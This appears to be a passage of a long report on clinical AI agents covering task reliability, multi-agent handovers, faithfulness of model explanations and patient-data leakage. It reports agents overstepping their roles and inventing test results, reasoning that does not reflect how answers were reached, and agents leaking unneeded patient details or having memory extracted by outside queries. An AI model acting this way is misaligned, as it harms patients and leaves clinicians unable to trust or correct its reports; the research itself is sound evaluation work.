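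The benchmarks show this clustering. If GPT-5.5 had the same 46% chance of completing each PhysicianBench task, it would succeed in all three attempts on about 10% of them. The actual figure is 28%, so it completes some tasks reliably and usually fails others. A hospital could in principle find out which tasks the agent does reliably and restrict it to those.

Errors also spread within a task. If the potassium agent read an outdated medication list, for example, the error would carry into its later steps. The 98% figure for those steps assumes correct input, and they may do much worse without it.

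#### What checking and recovery change

A check that catches and corrects half of the errors raises the success rate from 98% to 99% per step, and from 82% to 90% over ten steps. If it catches and corrects nine out of ten errors, the ten-step rate rises to 98%. These gains depend on the check failing for different reasons than the agent does. A second model that reads the same outdated medication list will probably approve the same wrong dose, and a tired clinician may approve it too.

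Checks also raise false alarms. If a check wrongly stops 2% of correct steps, it interrupts about 18% of ten-step tasks that the agent performs correctly.

Agents sometimes correct their own errors without any outside check. GLM-5.3-Flash once clicked the notes field instead of saving an order for a vaccine booster. The form stayed open, the agent clicked Save, and the system confirmed the order. This kind of recovery works when the error is visible and reversible. A clinic can cancel a blood test before the patient arrives, but it can't take back a message that the patient has already read and acted on.

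Repeated attempts at a task would help a clinic only if a person or program could tell which attempt was right. Qiao and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash attempt each task in a set 16 times. At least one attempt succeeded on 79% of the tasks, but all 16 succeeded on only 11%.

### When agents hand work to one another

Some developers split a task into jobs and give each job to a different agent. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether choosing the best agent for each job produces the best team. They used records of emergency patients with one of four abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis or pancreatitis. They first ran eight models alone on 1,190 cases and picked the best one for each job. They chose GPT-4o to request tests, GPT-4.1 to interpret the laboratory results and Gemini 2.0 Flash to make the diagnosis.

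On another 1,190 cases, this team of specialists diagnosed 67.7% of patients correctly. The best single agent reached 75.6% and the best of the other teams 77.4%. The specialists also invented test results in 165 cases (13.9%), compared with five (0.4%) for the best team.

The errors began at the handover between agents. GPT-4o sometimes stopped requesting tests too early, particularly scans for patients with pancreatitis. Gemini 2.0 Flash then lacked the data it needed, so it requested tests itself, which its role didn't allow, and made up the results. In the potassium example, one agent might leave out the patient's kidney function and the next might fill in a normal value. A doctor who saw only the final recommendation would have no reason to doubt it.

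Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite this study as showing that agents that rarely hallucinated alone did so at rates approaching 14% once linked. In the published comparison, however, the 14% and the 0.4% both come from linked teams. The best team even used two of the same models in different roles, with Gemini 2.0 Flash requesting and interpreting tests and GPT-4o making the diagnosis. The result is therefore evidence against using untested combinations, not against using teams of agents in general.

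The study covers four conditions at one hospital, and its models are now old, so 14% is not a good estimate for today's systems. Its advice still seems right that a hospital buying a summarising agent from one company and an ordering agent from another should test them together, however well each did alone.

### Failures that don't show up in the score

Most benchmarks use a frozen copy of the record, so nothing changes while the agent works. In a clinic, a new potassium result might arrive after the agent has read the old one but before it sends the order. MedAgentBench includes a simple test of stale data. When the task is to report a magnesium level from the last 24 hours and there isn't one, the correct answer is a code for "not available", and reporting an older value counts as wrong. But an agent can pass that test without having to detect changes made to the record while it works.

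An agent can also get the right result through unsafe steps. Qiao and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Terra to review GLM-5.3-Flash's work on the 601 tasks. The review found on-screen errors in 156 of them, most often an action aimed at the wrong control or record, yet GLM-5.3-Flash still got full credit on 53 of those tasks. Some of the errors were as harmless as the vaccine slip, but others could be serious in different circumstances, since an action on the wrong record might affect the wrong patient.

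In one task, the agent was looking for a patient's full contraceptive history, but a date filter from an earlier search was still on, so one search covered only 2018 to 2020. This run received the same score as a tool-call run that found records back to 2012.

Failure to escalate is even harder to detect. An agent in MedAgentBench can only read the record, write to it or finish, so it cannot hand the case to a person. It will sometimes score a point by guessing, but not by stopping because the record is contradictory. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite a benchmark outside medicine that gave a score of zero to both an agent that declined to answer and one that leaked a user's credit card details. They also cite research in which high-scoring medical models often overstated their confidence or failed to refer uncertain cases to a clinician.

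Newer benchmarks have begun to give agents credit for declining to answer. Qiao and colleagues include tasks from EHR-RobustGym, which tests whether an agent answers when the record supports an answer and abstains when it doesn't. The best model they ran on the full set got 15.5% right, while GPT-6.1 Terra got 69% right on a small sample. These scores combine answering and abstaining, so they don't show how often a model abstained when it should have.

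#### What evaluations usually measure

*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers on AI agents from January 2023 to April 2025. Technical measures such as accuracy or speed appeared in 83% of the papers, safety and governance measures in 53%, human factors such as trust and usability in 30%, and behaviour over time in only 5%.

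These figures cover agents in all industries, not just medicine. A paper counted towards a category if it contained a single relevant measure, so 53% is a generous estimate of how many evaluated safety in any depth. The review's overall technical share is also lower than the shares for the two groups that make it up, academic papers (96%) and industry papers (87%), which is impossible. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, though the imbalance is probably real. Fan and colleagues found a similar imbalance in medicine, where studies assess safety, uncertainty and the reliability of an agent's process less consistently than its task performance.

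The 5% matters most for a hospital that plans to use an agent for years. Guidelines change, vendors update their models and staff get used to the software, so an agent that did well in a test in January may do worse by December.

### Evidence from real patients

Prospective studies, which follow patients from the start and record what happens, could fill many of these gaps. The largest recent example, *AI-based clinical decision support for primary care* (Korom et al., 2025), tested an advisory language-model tool that reviewed clinicians' decisions and flagged possible mistakes. The study compared almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, some with the tool and some without. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

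This study is encouraging, and much closer to real care than any benchmark. Clinicians could still ignore the tool, however, which places it at A1 on Liu and Liu's scale. The study shows that a model can catch some human errors, but not how often an agent would make its own errors if it placed the orders.

For agents that act, the best real-world numbers still come from Utah's prescription pilot, where physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. The pilot's size limits what it can show about serious harm. If none of the 250 patients in Phase One had a serious incident, the true rate of such incidents could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. If the 1,000 patients in Phase Two also had none, the upper limit for both phases combined would fall to about 0.24%.

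## Can anyone tell why a clinical agent did what it did?

Suppose the potassium agent lowers a patient's spironolactone and her heart failure gets worse over the next month. The patient, her doctor and the hospital might all ask why the agent changed the dose. The hospital could produce a record of the agent's steps, the reasons the model wrote down, the sources it cited or a ranking of the data that influenced it. People use the word "explanation" for all four, but each answers a different question.

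### Four kinds of explanation

A trace is the record of what an agent read, which tools it called and what they returned. For the potassium agent, it would show that the agent retrieved a reading of 4.8 from three months ago, read a medication list, opened a particular edition of the guideline and prepared a lower dose. The program that passes along the model's tool calls can write this record, so the trace doesn't depend on the model describing its own actions correctly. This makes it the best evidence of what happened, but it is also another store of patient data to protect. An investigator could see from the trace if the medication list was outdated, but not why the agent reduced the spironolactone rather than the ACE inhibitor, or why it didn't wait for the repeat test.

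Stated reasoning is text in which a model gives reasons for its output. Researchers call it a chain of thought when it proceeds step by step. The potassium agent might write that the patient's potassium has risen by 1.1, that spironolactone tends to raise potassium, and that a lower dose should bring the level down. This reasoning is medically sensible, but it may not be how the model reached its decision. The model might have prepared the same order for any patient with high potassium and spironolactone on their medication list, whatever the earlier reading was.

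Cited sources let a clinician check a claim against something outside the model. The agent could link to the guideline passage that recommends a repeat test within three days. But if the same link appeared next to the dose change, that change would look just as well supported, even though the passage is only about testing. A citation also doesn't show whether the model used the source or found it afterwards.

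The fourth kind measures which inputs mattered. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* describes the common methods. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, while LIME and SHAP split a prediction into contributions from each input. SHAP uses a method from game theory that adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction.

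Suppose a model estimates the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm at 2% with no patient data, 10% with only the potassium result, 4% with only the kidney function and 20% with both. The potassium result raises the estimate by 8 points if it is added first and 16 if it is added second, so its contribution is the average, 12 points. Kidney function contributes 6 points by the same method, and together they account for the whole rise from 2% to 20%.

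These numbers don't show why potassium matters to the model, or whether it causes the risk. The method is also hard to apply to an agent, which produces a series of tool calls and messages rather than a single number to divide among the inputs. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* criticises such methods as unstable and only loosely tied to the model's logic, even when they are applied to ordinary image models.

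### How researchers test whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, whereas it only has to sound right to be plausible. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) gives the example of a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student will do well on exams until a question depends on a subtle finding in the heart tracing.

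Most tests of faithfulness work by changing something and observing the effect. Suppose the potassium agent gives poor kidney function as its reason for lowering the dose. A tester can copy the record, replace the kidney result with a normal one and run the agent again. If the agent still lowers the dose, poor kidney function wasn't necessary for the decision, and if it still cites poor kidney function as the reason, the new explanation is false.

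*Position* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which researchers change the factors described as decisive in the model's reasoning and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Other researchers add a hidden cue to the question and check whether it appears in the reasoning, or corrupt the reasoning partway through and check whether the answer stays the same.

The deletion test's main weakness is that a decision can have more than one sufficient reason. If the high potassium and the poor kidney function would each be enough to justify a lower dose, removing only one would leave the decision unchanged. Both would then be classified as unnecessary, even though both were true and the model may have used both.

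A clinician might find it more useful to ask what would have to change for the agent to decide differently. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from a model's ability to identify a realistic change that would make another answer more appropriate. For the potassium agent, a clinician could ask how low the reading would have to be for the agent to leave the dose unchanged, then check the answer by running the agent with that reading.

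### What the tests have found in medical models

Bolla and colleagues ran the deletion test on six language models, using 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered a question and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the listed concepts changed the answer when removed.

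The share was 21% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and produce the justifications afterwards. That may be so, but a simpler explanation is that exam questions contain several clues pointing to the same answer. A model that can solve the case can still answer correctly without one of the clues, whereas a guess may change after any edit. A low share on easy questions could therefore partly reflect competence. Still, a clinician reading such a list can't assume that each item affected the answer.

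The study also found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only about 9% of their listed concepts. This is a reason for caution if a hospital wants to use a second model to confirm the first, but differences in wording and chance probably explain much of the mismatch between lists. When the same model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists overlapped by only 3% to 14%.

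Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the questions instead. They changed "acute" to "chronic", reversed findings such as a fever, or swapped the patient's age or sex, and recorded both the answer and the reasoning. When they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to one about the chronic form, Llama-3.1-8B wrote about the acute form anyway and gave the same answer. The results for 11 open models were as follows, with the 7.6% and 16.6% worked out by subtraction from the published figures:

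| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The 72.9% figure is easy to overinterpret. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. Good reasoning also doesn't have to mention a detail that makes no difference. The 16.6% seems more worrying, because in those cases the answer changed after the edit and a reader couldn't have learned why from the reasoning.

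Xu and colleagues then corrupted the reasoning itself by cutting it short, deleting a step or replacing a key word. Across 14 models, the median change in accuracy was about zero. The models could still see the question, so they could have solved it again from scratch. Nine of the open models also did about as well, at the median, when the researchers didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers call such reasoning "decorative", meaning it doesn't drive the answer. Calling reasoning decorative is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful, and decorative reasoning can still help a reader check the answer.

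Neither study tested an agent. The open models in Xu and colleagues' study were small, and the closed ones, such as GPT-4o, are well behind the best models of late 2026. A model working through a long task probably relies on its written reasoning more than a small model choosing between exam options does. The studies are good evidence that fluent medical reasoning can be unfaithful, but poor evidence of how often this happens in current agents.

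Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites one paper arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that the researchers planted, and another arguing that the measured rate of faithfulness depends on the software that classifies the answers.

### What explainable clinical agents offer so far

Collaco, Prabha and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, reviewed health-care agents with built-in explanations. They searched four databases in November 2025, screened 1,042 records and read 72 papers in full. Nine systems met their criteria. Six dealt with clinical tasks, such as reading chest X-rays or screening for mental illness, and three with biomedical research, such as finding biomarkers.

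All nine systems produced text explanations, usually as reasoning steps or separate outputs from several agents. Most also linked to guidelines, papers or databases. Only two measured which inputs influenced the output. One, ADAM-1, applies SHAP to a conventional prediction model for Alzheimer's disease that runs alongside its language-model agents. Two systems' explanations covered general behaviour as well as individual cases, which matters to a hospital looking for a pattern of errors.

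In ArgMed-Agents, a language model generates arguments for and against treatments, and a symbolic solver, a program that follows fixed logical rules, evaluates them. The arguments seem to play a real part in the choice, which can't be assumed of most stated reasoning. But the model could write a false argument, and the solver could then draw a logically valid conclusion from it.

None of the nine studies reported prospective use in a clinic. Five were proofs of concept and four were tests on existing data. According to Collaco and colleagues, most emphasised performance and made qualitative claims about interpretability, without systematically checking whether the explanations were faithful, whether clinicians understood them or whether they improved decisions. For example, the mental health screening system's developers described its assessments as transparent but didn't formally test this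 with users.

Collaco and colleagues argue that displaying reasoning steps or retrieved evidence can make an agent look transparent without making its explanation verifiable. A clinician may see a neat sequence of steps and conclude that she has seen how the agent decided. The researchers recommend linking each citation to the exact passage, saving tool outputs, recording which steps depended on which, and showing uncertainty and conflicting evidence. These measures would make an agent's claims much easier to check, but they wouldn't establish that its stated reasons were the real ones.

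### Does anyone need the explanation?

*Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (Robeznieks, 2025) reports an American Medical Association policy that clinical AI should normally be explainable, with rare exceptions. A qualified person must be able to interpret the explanation and act on it, and an independent body, rather than the developer, should judge whether the tool is explainable. The policy also puts a patient's right to transparency ahead of a company's wish to protect its intellectual property. The US Food and Drug Administration has similarly asked developers to let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation.

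Physicians also seem to want reasons for a diagnosis. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), evaluators complained that language models' diagnostic reasoning often lacked supporting evidence, and this reduced physicians' trust even when the diagnosis appeared right.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) disagree in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They argue that, for decisions about individual patients, current methods are unlikely to build justified trust, reveal how a model decides or reduce bias. They would prefer that developers rigorously test models both where they were built and elsewhere, and they caution against requiring explainability. Babic and colleagues made a related argument in *Science* in 2021. They call what people gain from after-the-fact explanations "ersatz understanding", as quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not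 what they appear'*. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation in the explanation for a cause.

Supporters of this view often compare AI with drugs, since doctors prescribe some medicines that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that radiography machines are a better comparison, because only trained specialists who understand how the machines can fail may operate them. Cinà and colleagues also argue that a hospital can demand both testing and explanation, and that an explanation may expose an implausible model before anyone spends money on a trial.

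Their best point is that explanations are easier to judge for some types of data than for others. A highlighted patch of an X-ray doesn't show what the model recognised there, but a clinician knows what glucose or body mass index means and can judge whether it should matter. Ghassemi and colleagues' objection is therefore stronger for images than for the potassium agent, which works mostly with named results and drugs. But a reason that the clinician can judge isn't necessarily faithful, because a language model can cite a sensible laboratory value that played no part in its decision.

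The AMA's policy is closer to the position of Ghassemi and colleagues than it first appears, because it says explainability must not replace clinical trials or other evidence of safety. They differ mainly on whether to require explanations that nobody has shown to be faithful.

Separating justifications from causes may help. A patient who asks why her dose changed probably wants a justification, meaning the reasons the change is right for her. Her doctor can check those reasons against her record and the guideline, and they remain good reasons even if the model reached its decision in some other way. A hospital investigating a harmful change needs to know what caused the agent to make it, so that it can tell whether the agent will do the same to the next patient.

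A clinician who must approve each action can give the patient her own justification. If the agent changes the dose under standing permission, nobody has thought through the reasons beforehand, so the patient gets either the model's text or a justification someone puts together afterwards. This is another reason to keep treatment changes at A2, at least until someone shows that agents' explanations are reliable.

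### Experiments that changed the explanation

Cinà and colleagues expect explanations to help clinicians notice when AI is wrong, while Ghassemi and colleagues doubt it. An experiment can test this only if it includes wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the participants saw only correct advice, so anything that made them trust the AI more would have looked helpful.

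In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray had influenced the model.

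Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. Heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the accuracy lost with the biased models, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better.

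A modest benefit is still possible, but the study is strong evidence against relying on heat maps to catch a biased model. The errors weren't well hidden. One model rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density rather than the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

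*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

#### Step-by-step reasoning

Written reasoning might work better, since doctors are used to reading it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI. Of the other three, one saw a GPT-4 diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw a list of five possible diagnoses from GPT-4, and one saw a GPT-4 diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases.

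The group with step-by-step reasoning did best, 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI and 7.2 above the group that saw the plain diagnosis. But asking GPT-4 for reasoning also changed its answers. It was right in 80% of the cases with reasoning and 75% without, so these radiologists had better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases where AI support made the most difference. In a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness, the group with reasoning still did better.

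When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with the plain output, and 80.0% with the list of five diagnoses. The reasoning was much safer than the list, but radiologists rejected wrong advice about as often with the plain output, which gave almost no explanation.

#### Citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested CORA, an agent they built to search dermatology guidelines and textbooks and answer with links to the passages it used. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers and sources, rated whether each source supported the answer it was cited for, and decided whether to change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

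The citations were a useful sign of whether CORA was right. When most of the physicians who rated a question judged at least one source supportive, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. Physicians who started with a wrong answer adopted CORA's correct one in 76.9% of cases when they thought a source supported it, and in 34.0% when they didn't.

Physicians who had the right answer often abandoned it when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one. They kept their answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed supportive. A passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof without containing the fact that decides the question.

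These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have called a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. The study doesn't prove that the citations caused the mistakes, but it suggests that a hospital shouldn't count on a link to the guideline to protect against a wrong dose, since the link may convince the clinician to approve the dose. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence, can occur without any explanation, but a persuasive explanation could make it worse.

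None of these experiments tested a full agent trace. In the most relevant study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), an AI in a primary care clinic grew more confident as its conversations with patients went on, but it was no more accurate when it was more confident. The paper infers that giving physicians the AI's reasoning is unlikely by itself to improve their diagnoses. This is a reasonable guess, but the analysis was exploratory and didn't compare physicians with and without the reasoning.

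### Long traces, teams of agents and changing models

A complete trace can be too long to read. A typical PhysicianBench task takes 27 tool calls. At 20 seconds per call, a clinician would need nine minutes to review them, and she could do many routine jobs herself in that time. In *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), three physicians tried a diagnostic agent that displays its steps, and one drawback was the time they needed to review the evidence it had retrieved. A short summary would be quicker to read, but if a language model writes it, the clinician is again relying on a model's description of what happened.

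Teams of agents add a further problem, because each agent may accurately explain its own step while the overall explanation is wrong. If the first agent's summary omits the patient's poor kidney function, the second may assume it is normal and accurately report that it chose the dose on that basis. To find the mistake, an investigator would have to check the first agent's summary against the original record. In Bedi and colleagues' experiment, where a team of agents invented test results, a trace would at least show that no tool had returned them.

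For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents for many industries. Eight of them said that an agent's behavior is hard to reproduce, since it may choose different tools or plans in similar situations. One had replaced a fixed keyword search with an agent that writes its own queries, which made the product more adaptable "at a cost of repeatability".

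This also makes faithfulness harder to test. Suppose the potassium agent lowers the dose in 90% of runs on the original record and in 60% of runs when the kidney result is changed to normal. The kidney result clearly affects the decision, but if each version were run once, the agent would lower the dose on the original and leave it unchanged on the edited version only 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4). A hospital would need to run each version many times and compare the rates.

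The model may also have changed by the time anyone investigates. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* defines accountability partly as being able to trace every decision to a specific model version. Chanda and colleagues used an open model for their physician study because a clinic can keep running the same version on its own computers, which they say isn't possible with services available only over the internet. If a vendor has withdrawn the version that changed the patient's dose, the hospital can still read the trace but can no longer rerun the case to find the cause.

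The AMA has asked for some of these protections where insurers use AI to refuse coverage. Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reports that the AMA wants insurers to disclose the tool's version history, and new audits whenever the model, its training data or the relevant guidelines change materially. Agents that change treatment should meet at least the same requirements. A hospital could keep a fixed set of test records, including copies with one result altered, and run them all through each updated version before using it with patients. This would show, for example, whether the new version had stopped responding to kidney function.

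## How do agents expose patient data, and what limits the exposure?

A trace can show how the potassium agent came to change a dose, but it contains a copy of the patient's results, drugs and notes. Most of the agent's other steps also copy her data or send it somewhere. Data exposure means that patient information reaches a person, system or store that should not have it. The exposure can be intentional or accidental, and it often involves no hacker.

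### Where one patient's data can go

The wrapper program has to send the model the potassium result of 5.9, the earlier results, the medication list and the recent notes before the model can produce anything. If an outside company runs the model, all of this leaves the hospital. That can be lawful, but what the company does with the data depends largely on its contract. *The rise of AI scribes*, a guide by the Canadian law firm Aird & Berlis, recommends finding out whether a vendor trains models on patients' data, who else receives the data, where and for how long the vendor stores it, and whether the vendor must report breaches.

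*Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to agents, separates leaks of training data from leaks of whatever the agent is working with at the time. The first kind threatens a patient only if somebody trains a model on her record. The model can then memorise a passage from her notes and later reproduce it for a stranger. A hospital can delete a note from a database, but nobody has a simple way to delete one from a trained model.

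The agent may also keep a memory across patients so that it can reuse what worked before. If the memory holds whole cases, a question about one patient could bring up another patient's details. Logs pose a similar risk, because engineers who would never have a reason to open a patient's chart may read that patient's data in the logs while looking for a fault.

The agent needs an account to access the record. If it uses a doctor's account, it can probably open every chart the doctor can, although its task concerns one patient. It might then send a scheduling agent a request to book the repeat test. The scheduling agent needs only the patient's name, the test and the deadline, but the potassium agent might forward its whole summary, including her heart failure. If another company runs the scheduling agent, her data leave the hospital a second time.

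An agent could send a message about a new dose to an old email address or to an online account that a relative can open. Even if the message is medically correct, whoever reads it could learn about a heart condition that the patient had kept private.

### A recorded meeting in Ontario

One well-documented exposure involved an AI scribe, a much simpler tool than the potassium agent. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario to the hospital, describes the breach.

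On 23 September 2024, the AI transcription tool Otter.ai joined a hospital's virtual hepatology rounds, where doctors discuss patients with liver disease, and recorded the discussion without notice. It then automatically emailed a summary and access to the transcript to the people on the invitation. A physician who had left the hospital in June 2023 had installed the tool on his own device that month, and it joined using the invitation in his personal calendar. He had used his personal email address for the invitations, against hospital policy, and the organiser never took him off the list.

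The doctors had discussed seven patients, and the transcript included names, diagnoses and treatments. The email was addressed to 65 people. When the hospital asked them to delete it, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital also told the former physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he didn't respond. The regulator wrote that the hospital should have asked Otter.ai directly.

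On 17 December, 85 days after the meeting, the hospital reported the breach and sent letters to five of the seven patients. The other two had died, so the hospital wrote to the estate trustee of one and put a copy of the letter in the record of the other, who had no known trustee.

Scassa, in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, calls the tool an AI agent. It acted without anyone's approval, but it was a simple note-taker that did no planning. It joined a meeting, transcribed it and emailed the result. An outdated invitation and permission to read a calendar were enough to cause the breach without an attack.

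The hospital has since used a firewall to block such tools on site. This probably wouldn't have stopped the breach, because the physician no longer worked there and used his own device. The regulator recommended a virtual lobby, where the host has to admit each participant, which would have given somebody a chance to notice the extra participant. It also recommended checking that people lose all their access when they leave, including calendar invitations.

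Under Ontario's later guidance on AI scribes, organisations should assess an AI system's privacy effects before introducing it and keep a record of the systems they have authorised (Baker McKenzie, *Canada Ontario AI scribe guidance signals emerging regulatory baseline*, 2026). Both steps are sensible, but a hospital can assess only the tools it knows about.

### Tools that nobody approved

Unapproved AI tools seem to be common in US health organisations. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (September 2026) reports on a survey of 250 US health leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. Of these, 72% said their organisations deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval, at least occasionally. Imprivata, which sells software for controlling access to hospital systems, commissioned the survey.

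*Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the 72% figure doesn't mean 72% of the tools are unapproved, or that all of the unapproved ones are agents. The figure also doesn't link any of these tools to an actual exposure. Imprivata's report gives no response rate or questionnaire and ends by promoting the company's products. The survey is decent evidence that hospitals often skip the approval process, but not of how much harm follows.

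In 35% of the organisations surveyed, agents work under a clinician's delegated identity, and another 46% use both delegated identities and separate software accounts. Only 16% use separate accounts alone. While 86% of the leaders were fairly confident that they could control what their agents do, only 17% thought their current methods for managing identities were good enough as they stood, according to Gliadkovskaya (2026) in *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval*.

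Having a chief AI officer oversee AI strategy doesn't seem to prevent unapproved deployment, which was more common under that arrangement (73%) than where a chief information officer (54%) or a chief information security officer (44%) was in charge. Chief AI officers may have found more unapproved deployment because they looked harder for it.

*Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a second survey, consistent with the first, in which 70% of 151 health leaders had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the IT department's knowledge. Some of these tools may be ordinary programs that employees wrote with AI, rather than agents.

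### What leaks from an agent's memory

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested an agent that answers clinicians' questions about health records. The agent ran on GPT-4o and had 200 earlier questions in its memory. A clinician's question can reveal a patient's condition. The researchers recovered 50 of the 200 questions in 30 attempts, using only the ability to send the agent queries.

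Over the 30 attempts, the agent retrieved 55 different stored questions, four at a time. Almost all of these leaked, and the other 145 stayed private because the agent never retrieved them. When the researchers changed how the agent matched new questions to old ones, they recovered only 20. GPT-4o is old, and a current model might refuse more of these requests. But a hospital could avoid relying on refusals by giving each patient a separate memory that the agent can't open while it works on anyone else.

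Memory may also leak more private data than any other part of an agent. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared how much private data an outsider could recover from an agent's memory, the documents it looked up and its tools. They recovered nearly everything from memory and often part of what the agent had looked up. Leakage through tools varied with the model provider and with how much of the tool's input and output the outsider could see.

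#### Disclosure without an attacker

An agent can also reveal a secret while doing what someone asked. Suppose a woman tells an assistant the date of an appointment, mentions a booking code in a second conversation, and in a third shares a directory showing that the code stands for a counselling programme. Only the three conversations combined reveal that she is in counselling. If she then asks for a packing list for the appointment, the assistant might mention the counselling.

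In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems, all using the same language model, on 288 invented cases of this kind. Each system handled each case three times, and a case counted as a disclosure if at least two of the three answers stated the complete secret, which the task never required. The systems disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, even though the model had instructions not to volunteer private facts. When the model was given the full history instead of selected memories, the rate was 22.9%.

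The model was small and met the benchmark's standard for completing the task in only 14% to 20% of cases, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a stronger model would do. Stronger models can still disclose information inappropriately. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which the highest rate of inappropriate disclosure from memory on frontier models was 69%.

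A hospital can't prevent this kind of disclosure by screening each record before it enters the memory, because each record may be harmless alone. In the potassium example, the patient might ask for a letter to her employer about the repeat blood test. The letter needs only the date and time, but the agent also has access to her drugs and diagnosis.

### What passes between agents

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) is mainly concerned with data that agents send to one another. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 tasks, a quarter of them in health care. Each task came with a set of sensitive details and a list of those it needed. A scheduling task, for example, needs the patient's name and preferred times but not her diagnosis. The researchers counted a leak whenever an unneeded detail appeared. They ran every task with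 a single agent and again with two agents, one coordinating the other.

| Where unneeded details appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final output of a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output of two agents | 27.2% |
| Memory shared by two agents | 46.7% |
| Messages between two agents | 68.8% |

The pairs produced cleaner final outputs than the single agents, but they leaked more overall. In health care, 62.4% of the paired runs leaked data internally but had a clean final output, compared with 41.7% across all fields. A hospital that checked only the final outputs would have missed these leaks. In one health-care workflow that El Yagoubi and colleagues audited, an agent sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned a clean appointment confirmation.

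In a further test of 100 tasks per model, the agents passed unneeded details to outside tools in 62% to 86% of tasks, depending on the model. Their logs contained such details in more than 60% of tasks.

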